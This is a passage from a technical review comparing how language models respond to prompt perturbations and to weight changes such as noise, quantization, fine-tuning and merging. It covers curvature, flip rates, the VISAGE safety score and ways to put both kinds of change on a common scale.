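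The same formula links parameter stability to input stability. Replacing one token with another changes the first layer's output, and a suitable change to that layer's weights could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the distance between parameters in the formula with the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. A wide basin then implies some stability to token swaps, provided the embeddings are very close, as they are for "hi" with and without a leading space.

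They call this analysis heuristic, and it covers only the first layer. It also excludes changes that greatly alter how the text splits into tokens, such as random capitals. Many typos change the tokenization too, so a wide basin is weak evidence that a model will do well on the typo tests in *Brittlebench*.

### Why random noise understates targeted changes

Random changes to many weights mostly cancel out, whereas targeted changes add up. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives the worst case for simple feed-forward networks. If every weight in the final layer can move by up to ε, the margin between two answers can change by up to 2ε times the sum of the layer's inputs. With 10,000 inputs of size 1 and ε = 0.001, the margin can change by up to 20, while random noise with a standard deviation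 of 0.001 typically changes it by about 0.14.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a more general account. They measure damage as a rise in loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Long training leaves the slope of the loss close to zero, so for a small change the damage depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes:

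damage ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature in the direction of the change

Suppose a model has 1,000 independent directions, one with a curvature of 100 and the rest with a curvature of 1. The average curvature is about 1.1, so a random move of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.0055. A move of the same length in the steep direction raises it by 0.5. Adding random noise can therefore be used to measure the average curvature, while a worst-case search is meant to find the largest. The formula is an approximation. When Watts and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning runs on a 60-million-parameter model, it usually overestimated the damage, most of all at high fine-tuning learning rates.

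Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction in three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest distance they tried along it. Fine-tuning fell between random noise and the worst direction. Along the direction of an official update to Qwen2.5-7B, scores changed much as they did under random noise. Along the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the basin was narrower. Fine-tuning on harmful examples made safety collapse quickly but left mathematics, coding and basic ability intact.

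The paper's tests on a small GPT-2 model show a large gap between the damage from random noise and the damage from fine-tuning. Noise of 0.015 per weight raised the model's loss on web text from 3.05 to 3.29. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised it to 5.14, even though, going by the units in the results table, it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that damage from ordinary fine-tuning can't exceed damage from random noise. The claim could hold only if fine-tuning is very short.

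Tests with random noise may still rank models correctly even if they understate the damage, but the evidence is mixed. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that favors regions of low curvature. These models degraded less than ordinary ones under random noise, 4-bit quantization and fine-tuning. But a GPT-2 model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, trained with a form of dropout (random disturbance during training), had a lower loss than the standard model under the heaviest noise (4.97 against 7.41) and a higher loss after the longest fine-tuning on mathematics (11.79 against 7.64).

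### The VISAGE score and its successors

In 2024, Peng and colleagues turned the noise test into a single safety score, VISAGE. They applied noise along random directions, with α running from −0.5 to 0.5, and at each step recorded S, the percentage of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse:

VISAGE = average of (100 − S), over altered models with S below 100

Suppose five altered models have S values of 0, 0, 0, 40 and 100. VISAGE leaves out the last because it is completely broken, so the score is (100 + 100 + 100 + 60) / 4 = 90. If that model counted, the score would be 72. Because of this exclusion, VISAGE mostly measures the depth of the basin and captures little of its width. A model that breaks at α = 0.1 and one that breaks at α = 0.4 could both score close to 100. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest adding a measure of width.

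Each VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 with none. LLaMA3-8B-instruct scored 81.1 with no system prompt and 90.4 with LLaMA2's system prompt. The score also depends on how the tester detects refusals. Peng and colleagues searched for keywords, and this method counted an untuned LLaMA2 model as refusing when it only repeated its instructions.

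Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning, but they tested this on only two models. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3 (or 77.4 in another of the paper's tables). After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2 complied with 85.2 percent of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2 percent. The higher-scoring model complied less often, as predicted, but both models had lost nearly all their safety.

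Later work adapted this idea. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the set of perturbations, within stated limits, that keep S below a chosen threshold, so it again takes width into account. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses VISAGE to compare ways of repairing safety in a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The best method scores 56.1. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages over 100 directions and tracks the fall in VISAGE during training. It also sets the range of α separately for each model, which suits tracking one model over time but makes scores for different models hard to compare.

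### Longer pretraining can increase sensitivity

A model can become more sensitive to changes in its parameters as it becomes more capable. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added noise to their weights, scaled to the spread of the weights before training. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer. The researchers call this effect progressive sensitivity. With more training, the noisy models at first improved, because the gains from training outweighed the growing sensitivity. Past some point they got worse, and that point came earlier with larger noise.

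They explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the squared error by s², but the noise then affects that feature too, which adds 2dγ²s to the error, where d is the network's width and γ is the noise level. Learning the feature therefore raises the noisy network's error when s is less than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.4, for example, lowers the error by 0.16 but adds 0.20 through the noise.

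The effect also appeared in a larger model after fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2 to 3 percent worse on several benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not see this in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues found that quantizing small models to 4 bits also did much more damage when the models had trained for longer.

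The number of training tokens may not be the main cause of rising sensitivity. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sensitivity as the KL divergence between a model's output distributions with and without weight noise. In SmolLM 3B and Apertus 8B, sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate (the size of each training step) was constant, and rose sharply once the developers began to lower the rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. In the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, every model's learning rate fell to zero and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens, so both factors probably matter.

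Chen and colleagues report the opposite, that basins widen during pretraining. The two results may describe different stages of training. Chen and colleagues trained their model on roughly 160 tokens per parameter, while the 30-million-parameter model that Springer and colleagues feature started at about 130 and went beyond 4,000.

### Before quantizing or merging a model

Noise tests can predict the effect of quantization if the rounding errors are small. The linearity theorem, from *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024), states that

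rise in perplexity ≈ Σ cₗ tₗ²

where tₗ is the size of the weight error in layer l as a fraction of the layer's norm, and cₗ is a constant that depends on the layer but not on the quantizer. If noise equal to 5 percent of a layer's norm raises perplexity by 0.1, then cₗ is 0.1 / 0.0025 = 40, and a quantizer with a 10 percent error in that layer should raise perplexity by 0.4. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that the theorem covers errors in the weights. It doesn't cover errors in a layer's output on real data, which methods such as GPTQ try to reduce.

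When rounding errors are larger, their pattern matters as well as their size. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) replaced the rounding errors in activations with random noise of the same size. The noise reproduced 17 percent of the extra perplexity caused by rounding at 4 bits and 0.1 percent at 2 bits. Keeping the size of every error and randomizing only its sign gave almost the same result, so most of the harm came from errors that were correlated with the values being rounded.

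Weights show a similar effect. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the shared values of clustered weights with random values in the same rank order. Doing this in two blocks of layers multiplied perplexity by more than 100,000, but correcting each layer's overall scale made the damage much smaller. Tests that add zero-mean noise to the weights largely miss such systematic shifts.

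A noise test can therefore help someone choose which of several models to quantize, but it can't show that a particular quantized copy works. The tester has to run the benchmarks on that copy to find out. VISAGE is narrower still because it covers only refusals under one system prompt, so it would not reveal a loss of coding ability.

The distance between two models poorly predicts whether merging them will work. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 1,821 apart, so their average lies about 910 from each, far outside the basin radius of 251 that Chen and colleagues give for random noise. But DeepSeek trained its distilled reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that model works even though it lies 359 from its starting point, also outside that radius. Training moved the parameters in a particular direction, and the effect of random noise is weak evidence about the effect of moving in that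 direction.

A better way to test a merge is to evaluate points on the line between the two models' weights. Peng and colleagues did this with LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, testing safety in 20 steps from one to the other. Safety stayed flat near the chat model and fell toward the untuned one. The midpoint is the simple average of the two models, so someone planning a merge can test it and points near it, using benchmarks for the abilities each model is meant to contribute.

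## What a single framework has to measure

A tester can run good input tests and good parameter tests and still be unable to combine the results. To combine them, the tester has to use the same output measure for both, state the size of each change, and have a rule for comparing those sizes. The tester also has to separate random changes from worst-case ones, apply input and parameter changes at the same time, cover long answers, and state what access to the model the test needs.

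European law already addresses both kinds of change but doesn't define a measure for either. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, it also requires measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes and against tampering with pre-trained components. It sets no robustness metric but directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements for high-risk systems. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, such as AI in medical devices.

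### One output quantity for both sides

Both literatures report accuracy, but accuracy can stay constant while many answers change. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After quantization, it gets 6 of those 70 wrong and 6 of the other 30 right. Its accuracy is still 70 percent, although 12 results have changed.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* calls these changes flips and reports several cases like this one. Quantizing Yi-6B-chat to 8 bits left its accuracy on MMLU unchanged but flipped 3.6 percent of the answers. At 4 bits, Llama2-7B-chat kept the same accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but 6.1 percent of its answers flipped.

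Nearly as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one. This is because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In Llama2-70B-chat quantized to 4 bits, 5 percent of the right answers on MMLU changed, against 13 percent of the wrong ones. About half of the wrong answers that changed became right. Overall, 3.2 percent of all answers went from right to wrong and 2.4 percent went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

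Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. When the researchers added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama2-13B-chat, its perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens it would have predicted correctly fell from 61 to 43 percent.

Flips have the same gaps as other right-or-wrong comparisons. Counting switches from one wrong answer to another, for example, would raise the MMLU figures by about 43 percent. KL divergence avoids these gaps, and so does total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

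TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A move from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4) has a total variation of 0.1.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared KL divergence and total variation on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. A flip is a change in the most probable next token, whether or not either token is right. The share of tokens that flipped was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. For copies of one model tested on one set of texts, ranking by KL divergence matched ranking by share of flips almost perfectly. Across different models and texts, KL divergence was lower for the copy with more flips in 11 percent of pairs, compared with 1 percent for total variation.

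KL divergence does worse across texts because it grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a few badly disturbed tokens can dominate the average. For example, if every token in a 100-token text has a divergence of 0.01, and a second text of the same length has one token with a divergence of 1 and none elsewhere, both texts average 0.01. In Felicio's data, a token's total variation was on average about half the square root of its divergence. That implies around five flips in the first text, while the second can have at most one because only one of its tokens was disturbed.

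This favors total variation for a joint framework, which will often have to compare results from different texts. But Felicio altered only the models' weights and stored intermediate values, not the prompts. The near-match with flips depends on the changes shifting the logits much as random noise would, and a typo in an important word may not do that.

The choice of output quantity can also reverse the ranking of input changes. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, replacing half the characters in a text changed GPT-2's generated output more than replacing half the tokens (0.93 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the token replacements gave a higher negative log-likelihood (10.2 against 6.7).

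No measure of distance can replace accuracy, because a change in output may be harmless or even helpful. Felicio compared two pruning methods on Gemma-3-4B at the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate. One lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. A joint report should therefore give total variation and flips alongside accuracy, all measured against the original model with the clean prompt.

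Measuring the effects of very small changes also requires scores precise enough to separate the leading tokens. In the 16-bit number format that Felicio used, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores at a median of 1.2 percent of positions. Almost any disturbance can change which of two tied tokens ranks first, so Felicio recomputed the final scores in 32 bits for the analyses that depended on small margins.

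### A stated budget on each side

A framework that expresses a perturbation budget as a percentage also has to state the unit. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, a 5 percent rate of keyboard typos changed GPT-2's output more than a 30 percent rate of synonyms (0.51 against 0.42). But the typo rate applies to characters and the synonym rate to words. If each character has a 5 percent chance of a typo, a five-letter word has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one, so part of the apparent difference in severity comes from the difference in units.

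As discussed earlier, a parameter budget also has to include the rule that scales the noise, or the full quantization recipe.

### A rule for comparing the budgets

Even if both budgets are well stated, they need a common scale. The ordinary distance between two sets of weights can't provide one, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

Consider a network with one input x and two weights, in which a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

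y = w₂ × max(0, w₁x)

A network with weights of 1 and 1 gives an output of 5 for an input of 5. A network with weights of 100 and 0.01 gives the same output, and the two networks agree on every other input. Suppose the same noise, 0.01, is added to the last weight, w₂, of each. In the first network, w₂ goes from 1 to 1.01 and the output rises by 1 percent. In the second, w₂ goes from 0.01 to 0.02 and the output doubles.

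*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this rescaling to challenge the idea that networks generalize better when their loss is flat around the trained weights. The paper proves that for any trained ReLU network with nonzero curvature, another set of weights computes the same function with arbitrarily large curvature. Flatness as usually measured therefore depends on the weights as well as the function they compute.

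Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow similar changes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes the first four in the table, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes the last. An attention head in a transformer combines information from different tokens. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on made of two matrices.

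| Part of the model | Change that leaves every output probability the same |
|---|---|
| Query and key weights of an attention head | Multiply one by c and divide the other by c |
| Value and output weights of an attention head | Multiply one by c and divide the other by c |
| Up and down weights of a SwiGLU layer, a common type of feed-forward layer | Multiply one by c and divide the other by c, separately for each channel |
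| The two LoRA matrices | Multiply one by c and divide the other by c |
| Final matrix that produces the logits | Add the same list of numbers to every token's row |

Some designs restrict these changes. For example, attention heads that share their keys and values must also share c. The last change shifts every logit equally, so it can move the weights any distance without changing any probability, provided the model doesn't reuse that matrix as its embedding table.

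Released models don't typically have extreme imbalances. In the eight public models Kim checked, balancing the paired weights took factors between 0.84 and 1.08. But some compression tools rescale a model before rounding it. Noise tests run before and after this rescaling could give different results, even though the rescaling itself doesn't change the model's outputs.

Rescaling can also distort the results of tests that use gradients, because multiplying a weight by c divides its gradient by c. Kim took an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and made a second version with different weights but the same predictions. Kim then pruned both versions by removing the 22 attention heads that a gradient score ranked lowest. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model scored 94.8 percent and the other 50.9 percent, about the same as guessing.

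Scaling noise to each layer's norm, as Peng and colleagues do, only partly solves the problem. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a similar correction. It multiplies curvature by the squared norm of the weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling a whole layer. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling single neurons can still change such measures.

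For example, a layer might have two weights of 1, each feeding its own neuron. Noise equal to 1 percent of the layer's norm, spread evenly, changes each weight by 0.01. Multiplying the first weight by 100 and dividing that neuron's outgoing weight by 100 leaves the function the same but raises the layer's norm from 1.4 to 100, so 1 percent noise now changes each weight by 0.71. The second neuron's incoming weight is still 1, but it receives 71 times as much noise as before.

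The gradient with respect to the input depends on the input's units. Kim notes that rewriting the weights without changing the function leaves this gradient unchanged, but changing the input's units does not. If a tester records pixel brightness from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the gradient becomes 255 times larger. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Shu and Zhu (2019) warn that when someone perturbs an image and the parameters together, their relative scale can exaggerate the image's contribution. This affects the Jacobian norm, which is the length of the gradient of the output with respect to the perturbed quantities.

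One solution is a reparameterization-invariant measure, which stays the same when a perturbation is written in other units or coordinates. Shu and Zhu designed FI to have this property. But such a measure can't by itself determine how large a real change must be to do harm. Suppose the right answer's lead, in logits, is 1 − θ in model A and 1 − 100θ in model B, where θ is a parameter that starts at zero. Model B is model A with θ in different units, so an invariant measure must give both the same score. If quantization shifts θ by 0.02 in each model, the right answer still leads by 0.98 in model A but trails by 1 in model B, which then gives the wrong answer.

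The two models respond differently to that quantizer because it rounds the stored numbers. Rescaling is therefore a problem for claims about the function a model computes, but not for claims about how one stored copy of the model responds to one procedure. A framework needs both an invariant measure for comparing sensitivities and a measure of how far actual typos or an actual quantizer move the output.

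### Separate random and worst-case results

If a tester searches for the most harmful prompt but adds only random noise to the weights, the model will tend to look more fragile to input changes than to weight changes, whether or not it is. A single framework needs to measure the effects of both random and worst-case changes to inputs and weights, and should compare only results of the same type.

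*How Perturbations Propagate* compares deliberately harmful input changes with random ones. The researchers chose token positions at random and used gradients to find the 50 replacements at each position most likely to raise the model's loss. They tested all 50 and kept the most damaging one. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. The chosen tokens did more damage than the random ones in all six models.

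The worst case matters most if someone may attack the model, while random changes are a better guide to accidents. Felicio found that most compression methods shifted the gap between the two leading tokens about as much as random weight noise did (0.92 to 1.01 times as much) when both moved the output equally far. This supports using random noise as a stand-in for compression if the tester sets the size of the noise by its effect on the output. Noise that only matches the rounding errors in size can do far less harm than they do, as the activation experiments showed.

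Because a search can miss the most harmful change, the damage it finds is only a lower limit on the worst case.

### An interaction term

Separate tests can't reveal whether a typo does more harm in a quantized model than in the original. To find out, the tester has to run the same questions under four conditions: neither change, the input change alone, the parameter change alone, and both. The interaction is then

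interaction = joint damage − input damage − parameter damage

A positive value means that the two changes together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. This value depends on the scale used to measure damage. In the earlier example of a quantized model on a phone, the interaction is zero in logits and about one percentage point in probability. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the interaction is one whole answer, because the two changes together caused an error and neither did alone. Researchers therefore have to report the scale, and an interaction found only in right-or-wrong scores may come from the threshold between right and wrong.

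### Validity for long answers

A multiple-choice test can miss instability that appears when a model writes at length. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that quantizing Llama2-70B-chat to 8 bits flipped 3.3 percent of its answers on MMLU but 12.5 percent on GSM8K, where it has to work through several steps. Length is probably not the only reason, since harder tasks generally have more flips and GSM8K was harder for this model. On TriviaQA, where it wrote short factual answers, only 2.1 percent flipped. GPT-4 rated the 8-bit version 7.06 out of 10 in open-ended conversation, compared with 7.43 for the original, although quantization had lowered MMLU accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

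Small changes per token can accumulate. If each token had an independent 1 percent chance of changing, a 200-token answer would stay unchanged only 13 percent of the time. Felicio found that changed tokens cluster, so the real share of unchanged answers is probably higher. Many of the changed answers may also still be correct. Felicio cautions that single-token statistics do not measure how changes compound once a model continues from its own altered text.

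Long answers need two measurements. One compares probabilities token by token along a fixed reference answer, as in Maloyan's definition of R_stab. The other checks whether the finished answer is still correct when the model writes freely.

### A stated level of access

The tester's access to the model limits which of these measurements are possible. A tester who can only send prompts and read the replies can measure accuracy and flips under altered prompts, and can search for harmful prompts by trial and error. If the provider offers both an original and a compressed version, the tester can compare them with the same methods, but can't set the size of the parameter change.

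Total variation and KL divergence require token probabilities, though a partial list may be enough. Felicio used the 64 most probable tokens and grouped the rest together, which understated total variation by a median of only 0.1 percent. The tester also needs probabilities for a reference answer that the model didn't just write, so an API that returns probabilities only for newly generated text isn't sufficient. Adding noise to the weights requires access to the weights, and FI requires gradients.

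A report should state the model access used to compute each score, because a change in access can change what the score measures, as it did in Maloyan's API estimate of R_stab.

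## Converting input changes and parameter changes to a common scale

A typo changes the prompt and quantization changes the weights, but the model multiplies the two together, so a change to either can have the same effect on the result. A tester can calculate the weight change that would have the same effect as a given typo, or measure how far the typo and quantization each move the model's internal state. Most of the researchers who developed these methods wanted to explain how models learn from a prompt or to make training easier, so there is little evidence on how well the methods measure stability.

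### Inside a single layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W. If the input changes by d, a weight change D gives the same output on the original input when

W(x + d) = (W + D)x, with D = (Wd)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Here xᵀ is x written as a row, and ‖x‖² is its squared norm. Suppose a layer has one output, weights W = (1, 1) and input x = (3, 4), so the output is 7. Adding d = (0.3, 0.4) to the input raises the output to 7.7. The formula gives the weight change D = 0.7 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.084, 0.112). With the new weights (1.084, 1.112), the original input also gives 7.7. The identity is exact for changes of any size, provided x isn't all zeros.

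d and D have the same effect only on that input. On the input (6, 8), adding d raises the output by 0.7, but D raises it by 1.4. On the input (4, −3), d again adds 0.7, but D has no effect. Each input change therefore needs its own D, whereas quantization applies the same D to every input.

The formula also converts the size of an input change into the size of a weight change, but the conversion is misleading. In the example, d is 10 percent of the norm of x, and D is 9.9 percent of the norm of W. The percentage for D can never be larger than the percentage for d, but it can be far smaller. Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random numbers and the input moves by 10 percent in a random direction. The norm of D is then only about 0.16 percent of the norm of W. Random noise on the weights would have to be 64 times larger, or 10 percent of the norm of W, to move the output as far. The same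 input change therefore corresponds to a weight change of either 0.16 or 10 percent, depending on whether the weight change is tailored to that input or random.

Converting a parameter change into an equivalent input change is often impossible. Suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, both with a weight of 1, and rounding changes the weights to 1.1 and 0.9. For an input of 1, the outputs are now 1.1 and 0.9. No input to the original layer can produce these outputs, because its two outputs are always equal. The first matrix in a transformer's feed-forward layer usually has more outputs than inputs, so most changes to it have no equivalent input change.

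### Treating a prompt as a weight change

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer that processes each token separately. The rest of the prompt can affect the feed-forward layer's output for a token only by changing what the attention layer passes on. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) uses this to convert a stretch of text into a weight change.

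Let A(C, x) be the attention output for token x when the context C comes before it, and A(x) the output without that context. The theorem requires only that A(x) is not zero. If W is the first matrix of the feed-forward layer, then adding

ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

to W makes the block compute the same output without the context as it originally did with it. This is the single-layer identity again, with the shift in attention output as d. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same list of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix. It is also the smallest weight change, measured by its norm, that gives W's original output for that token.

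Real blocks also have a skip connection, which carries the attention output around the feed-forward layer and adds it back afterward. The context shifts this carried output too, so Dherin and colleagues add the same shift to a bias, a constant that the feed-forward layer adds to its output. They then repeat the calculation block by block. In a 10-layer transformer they trained on linear regression, the output with the context matched the output with the patched weights to within about a millionth.

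Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position in the text and to blocks with layer normalization. But many current language models have no biases to absorb the shift. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, find other places to put it, such as the last matrix of the feed-forward layer in Llama, or a vector in Gemma that scales the layer's output. They tested this on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt that asked for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. At 32-bit precision, the patched model, run without the prompt, produced the same token as the original at every step. In a common 16-bit format, the tokens matched only 87.5 percent of the time until the researchers switched to a patch less sensitive to rounding.

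These theorems are about adding or removing text, but the algebra depends only on the shift in the attention output, so it should also work for a typo that replaces an earlier token. The size of the typo could then be measured in the same units as a quantization error.

Comparing those sizes would still be difficult. Goldwaser and colleagues had to compute a new patch for every token, so one typo in a prompt becomes hundreds of different weight changes over a long answer. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed weight change can represent a context exactly, but they approximate one by choosing the change that best fits up to 100 sample tokens. The approximation improved on new tokens as the sample grew, but this was in a one-layer model trained on linear regression, which is very different from a language model reading a prompt with a typo.

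The size of the patch also depends on where the tester puts it. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight changes give the same output. In theory, changing only the final layer could reproduce the effect of the whole prompt, but they spread the change over all layers to keep each part small. Even within one matrix, rescaling the weights changes the size of the smallest patch. A claim that a typo equals a weight change of 0.3 percent would therefore mean little unless the layers, tokens and scaling were also given.

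### Measuring both changes at the hidden state

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model holds for a token at a given layer. Typos and most weight changes affect the output by moving the last hidden state, h, which the model multiplies by an output matrix to get the logits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, ask how far h can move before the output probabilities change by more than a chosen amount ε. They call the answer the Token Constraint Bound (TCB), and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR under the title *How Stable is the Next Token?*. It is

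TCB = ε / √(Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

where oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is that token's row in the output matrix, and μ is the average of the rows, weighted by probability. The square root is the Jacobian norm of the probabilities with respect to h.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their rows are a distance of 1 apart. The rows lie 0.3 and 0.7 from the average, so the square root is √(0.49 × 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.49), or 0.297. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.1/0.297, or 0.34. If h moves that far in the most harmful direction, the norm of the change in probabilities is 0.106, slightly over the limit of 0.1, because the formula assumes that the probabilities change linearly with h.

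In the example, the answer flips when h moves 0.85 toward the second token. With ε = 1, the value that Liu, Wang and colleagues use in all their experiments, the bound is 3.4, four times that distance. The bound therefore can't serve as a safe limit, although the paper's abstract describes it as the largest disturbance the model can withstand before its leading prediction "significantly changes". The paper uses the score only to compare one state with another, which is reasonable.

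Comparing bounds can also be misleading. If 10,000 tokens are equally likely and each row lies at a distance of 1 from the average, the bound is 100ε, against 3.4ε for the two tokens above. The higher bound implies that the model is much more stable, although the slightest change decides which token comes first. The same problem appears in the experiments, which mainly used Llama-3.1-8B. On 309 varied prompts, the bound rose almost in step with how widely the model spread its probability (a correlation of 0.95) and tended to fall as the gap between the top two logits grew (−0.40). It rose with that gap (0.62) only on 360 prompts chosen for high confidence. For a tester who cares about changed answers, the bound is therefore suitable only where the model is already confident.

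A high bound also doesn't mean the answer is right. On one grade-school math problem, adding the clarification "7 days" raised the bound from 8 to 47 and lowered accuracy from 100 percent to zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that rewriting prompts to raise both accuracy and the bound also made the answers more robust. On MMLU questions that the model found ambiguous, worst-case accuracy under altered prompts rose from 15 to 30 percent. But they call the table of these results "illustrative of observed trends", and accuracy on unaltered prompts also rose, from 40 to 70 percent, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the bound.

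A tester could put a typo and a quantizer on this scale by measuring how far each moves h and dividing that distance by the bound. The two ratios would have the same units, and doubling every number in h while halving the output matrix would leave them unchanged. But quantizing the output matrix itself would not move h, so it would need separate treatment.

Distance alone leaves out the direction of the movement, which matters a great deal in Hu and colleagues' study of rewritten questions. Their risk score combines the answer margin with displacement, which is how far the rewriting moves the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer, and local gain, which is the factor by which that distance grows or shrinks over the next few layers. With all three, the score correctly ranked 95 percent of pairs of failed and successful rewritings for Qwen3-32B, up from 87 percent, and 91 percent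 for Gemma 4 31B, up from 79 percent. They tested the score on questions and kinds of rewriting it had not been fitted to, but they chose the layers after looking at results from the same dataset, which probably makes the score look more accurate than it is.

The combination did less well on ReClor, a reading-comprehension test. The original score ranked 93 percent of Qwen's pairs correctly, compared with 96 percent for the margin alone. It also predicted an average failure rate of 10 percent, when the real rate was 2.5 percent. With only 15 failures, the comparison is weak evidence about which ranks better, but the predicted failure rate was clearly too high.

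The experiments on direction are more convincing. For 72 rewritten questions that Qwen got wrong, Hu and colleagues moved the hidden state at layer 54 of 64 halfway back to its value for the original question. This restored the right answer in 51 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for random moves of the same length. They had also tried to predict failures by using gradients at a layer halfway through the model to estimate how far each rewriting would push the margin toward zero. This estimate ranked only 68 percent of pairs correctly, worse than the original margin alone. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and rewriting a sentence is evidently a larger change.

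All of these tests changed the input. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, come closer to a common scale, because they apply one measure to both kinds of change. They average a layer's hidden states over the text and compute

divergence = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

The two averages can come from a clean and a noisy prompt in the same model, or from the same clean prompt before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used LoRA on a few layers at a time. Fine-tuning early layers disturbed the processing of clean prompts most, because the disturbance persisted through every later layer. The models fine-tuned in early layers also gained the least accuracy on noisy prompts.

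Comparisons between models are less reliable. With three kinds of typing error, the divergence at the last layer was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3-8B but only 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama still answered correctly 87 to 90 percent of the questions it had got right on clean prompts, compared with 60 to 72 percent for Phi. A distance between hidden states evidently means something different in each model. This is a reason to measure the distance between output distributions instead, as FI does, because probabilities have the same meaning in every model.

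### A norm that covers weights and inputs

A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, define such a limit for changes to weights and inputs together. They wanted a learning rate that engineers could tune on a small network and reuse on a larger one, but the definition also provides a common scale for stability.

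They treat a network as modules, such as layers, and give each one a sensitivity and a norm for changes to its weights. A module is "well-normed" if a small weight change moves its output by no more than the norm of that change, and a small input change moves its output by no more than the sensitivity times the size of the input change. It follows that

change in output ≤ norm of weight change + sensitivity × size of input change

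The terms for input changes and parameter changes are both in units of output, so a tester can compare or add them. Both are also worst-case limits, which avoids the mistake of comparing a random change with a targeted one.

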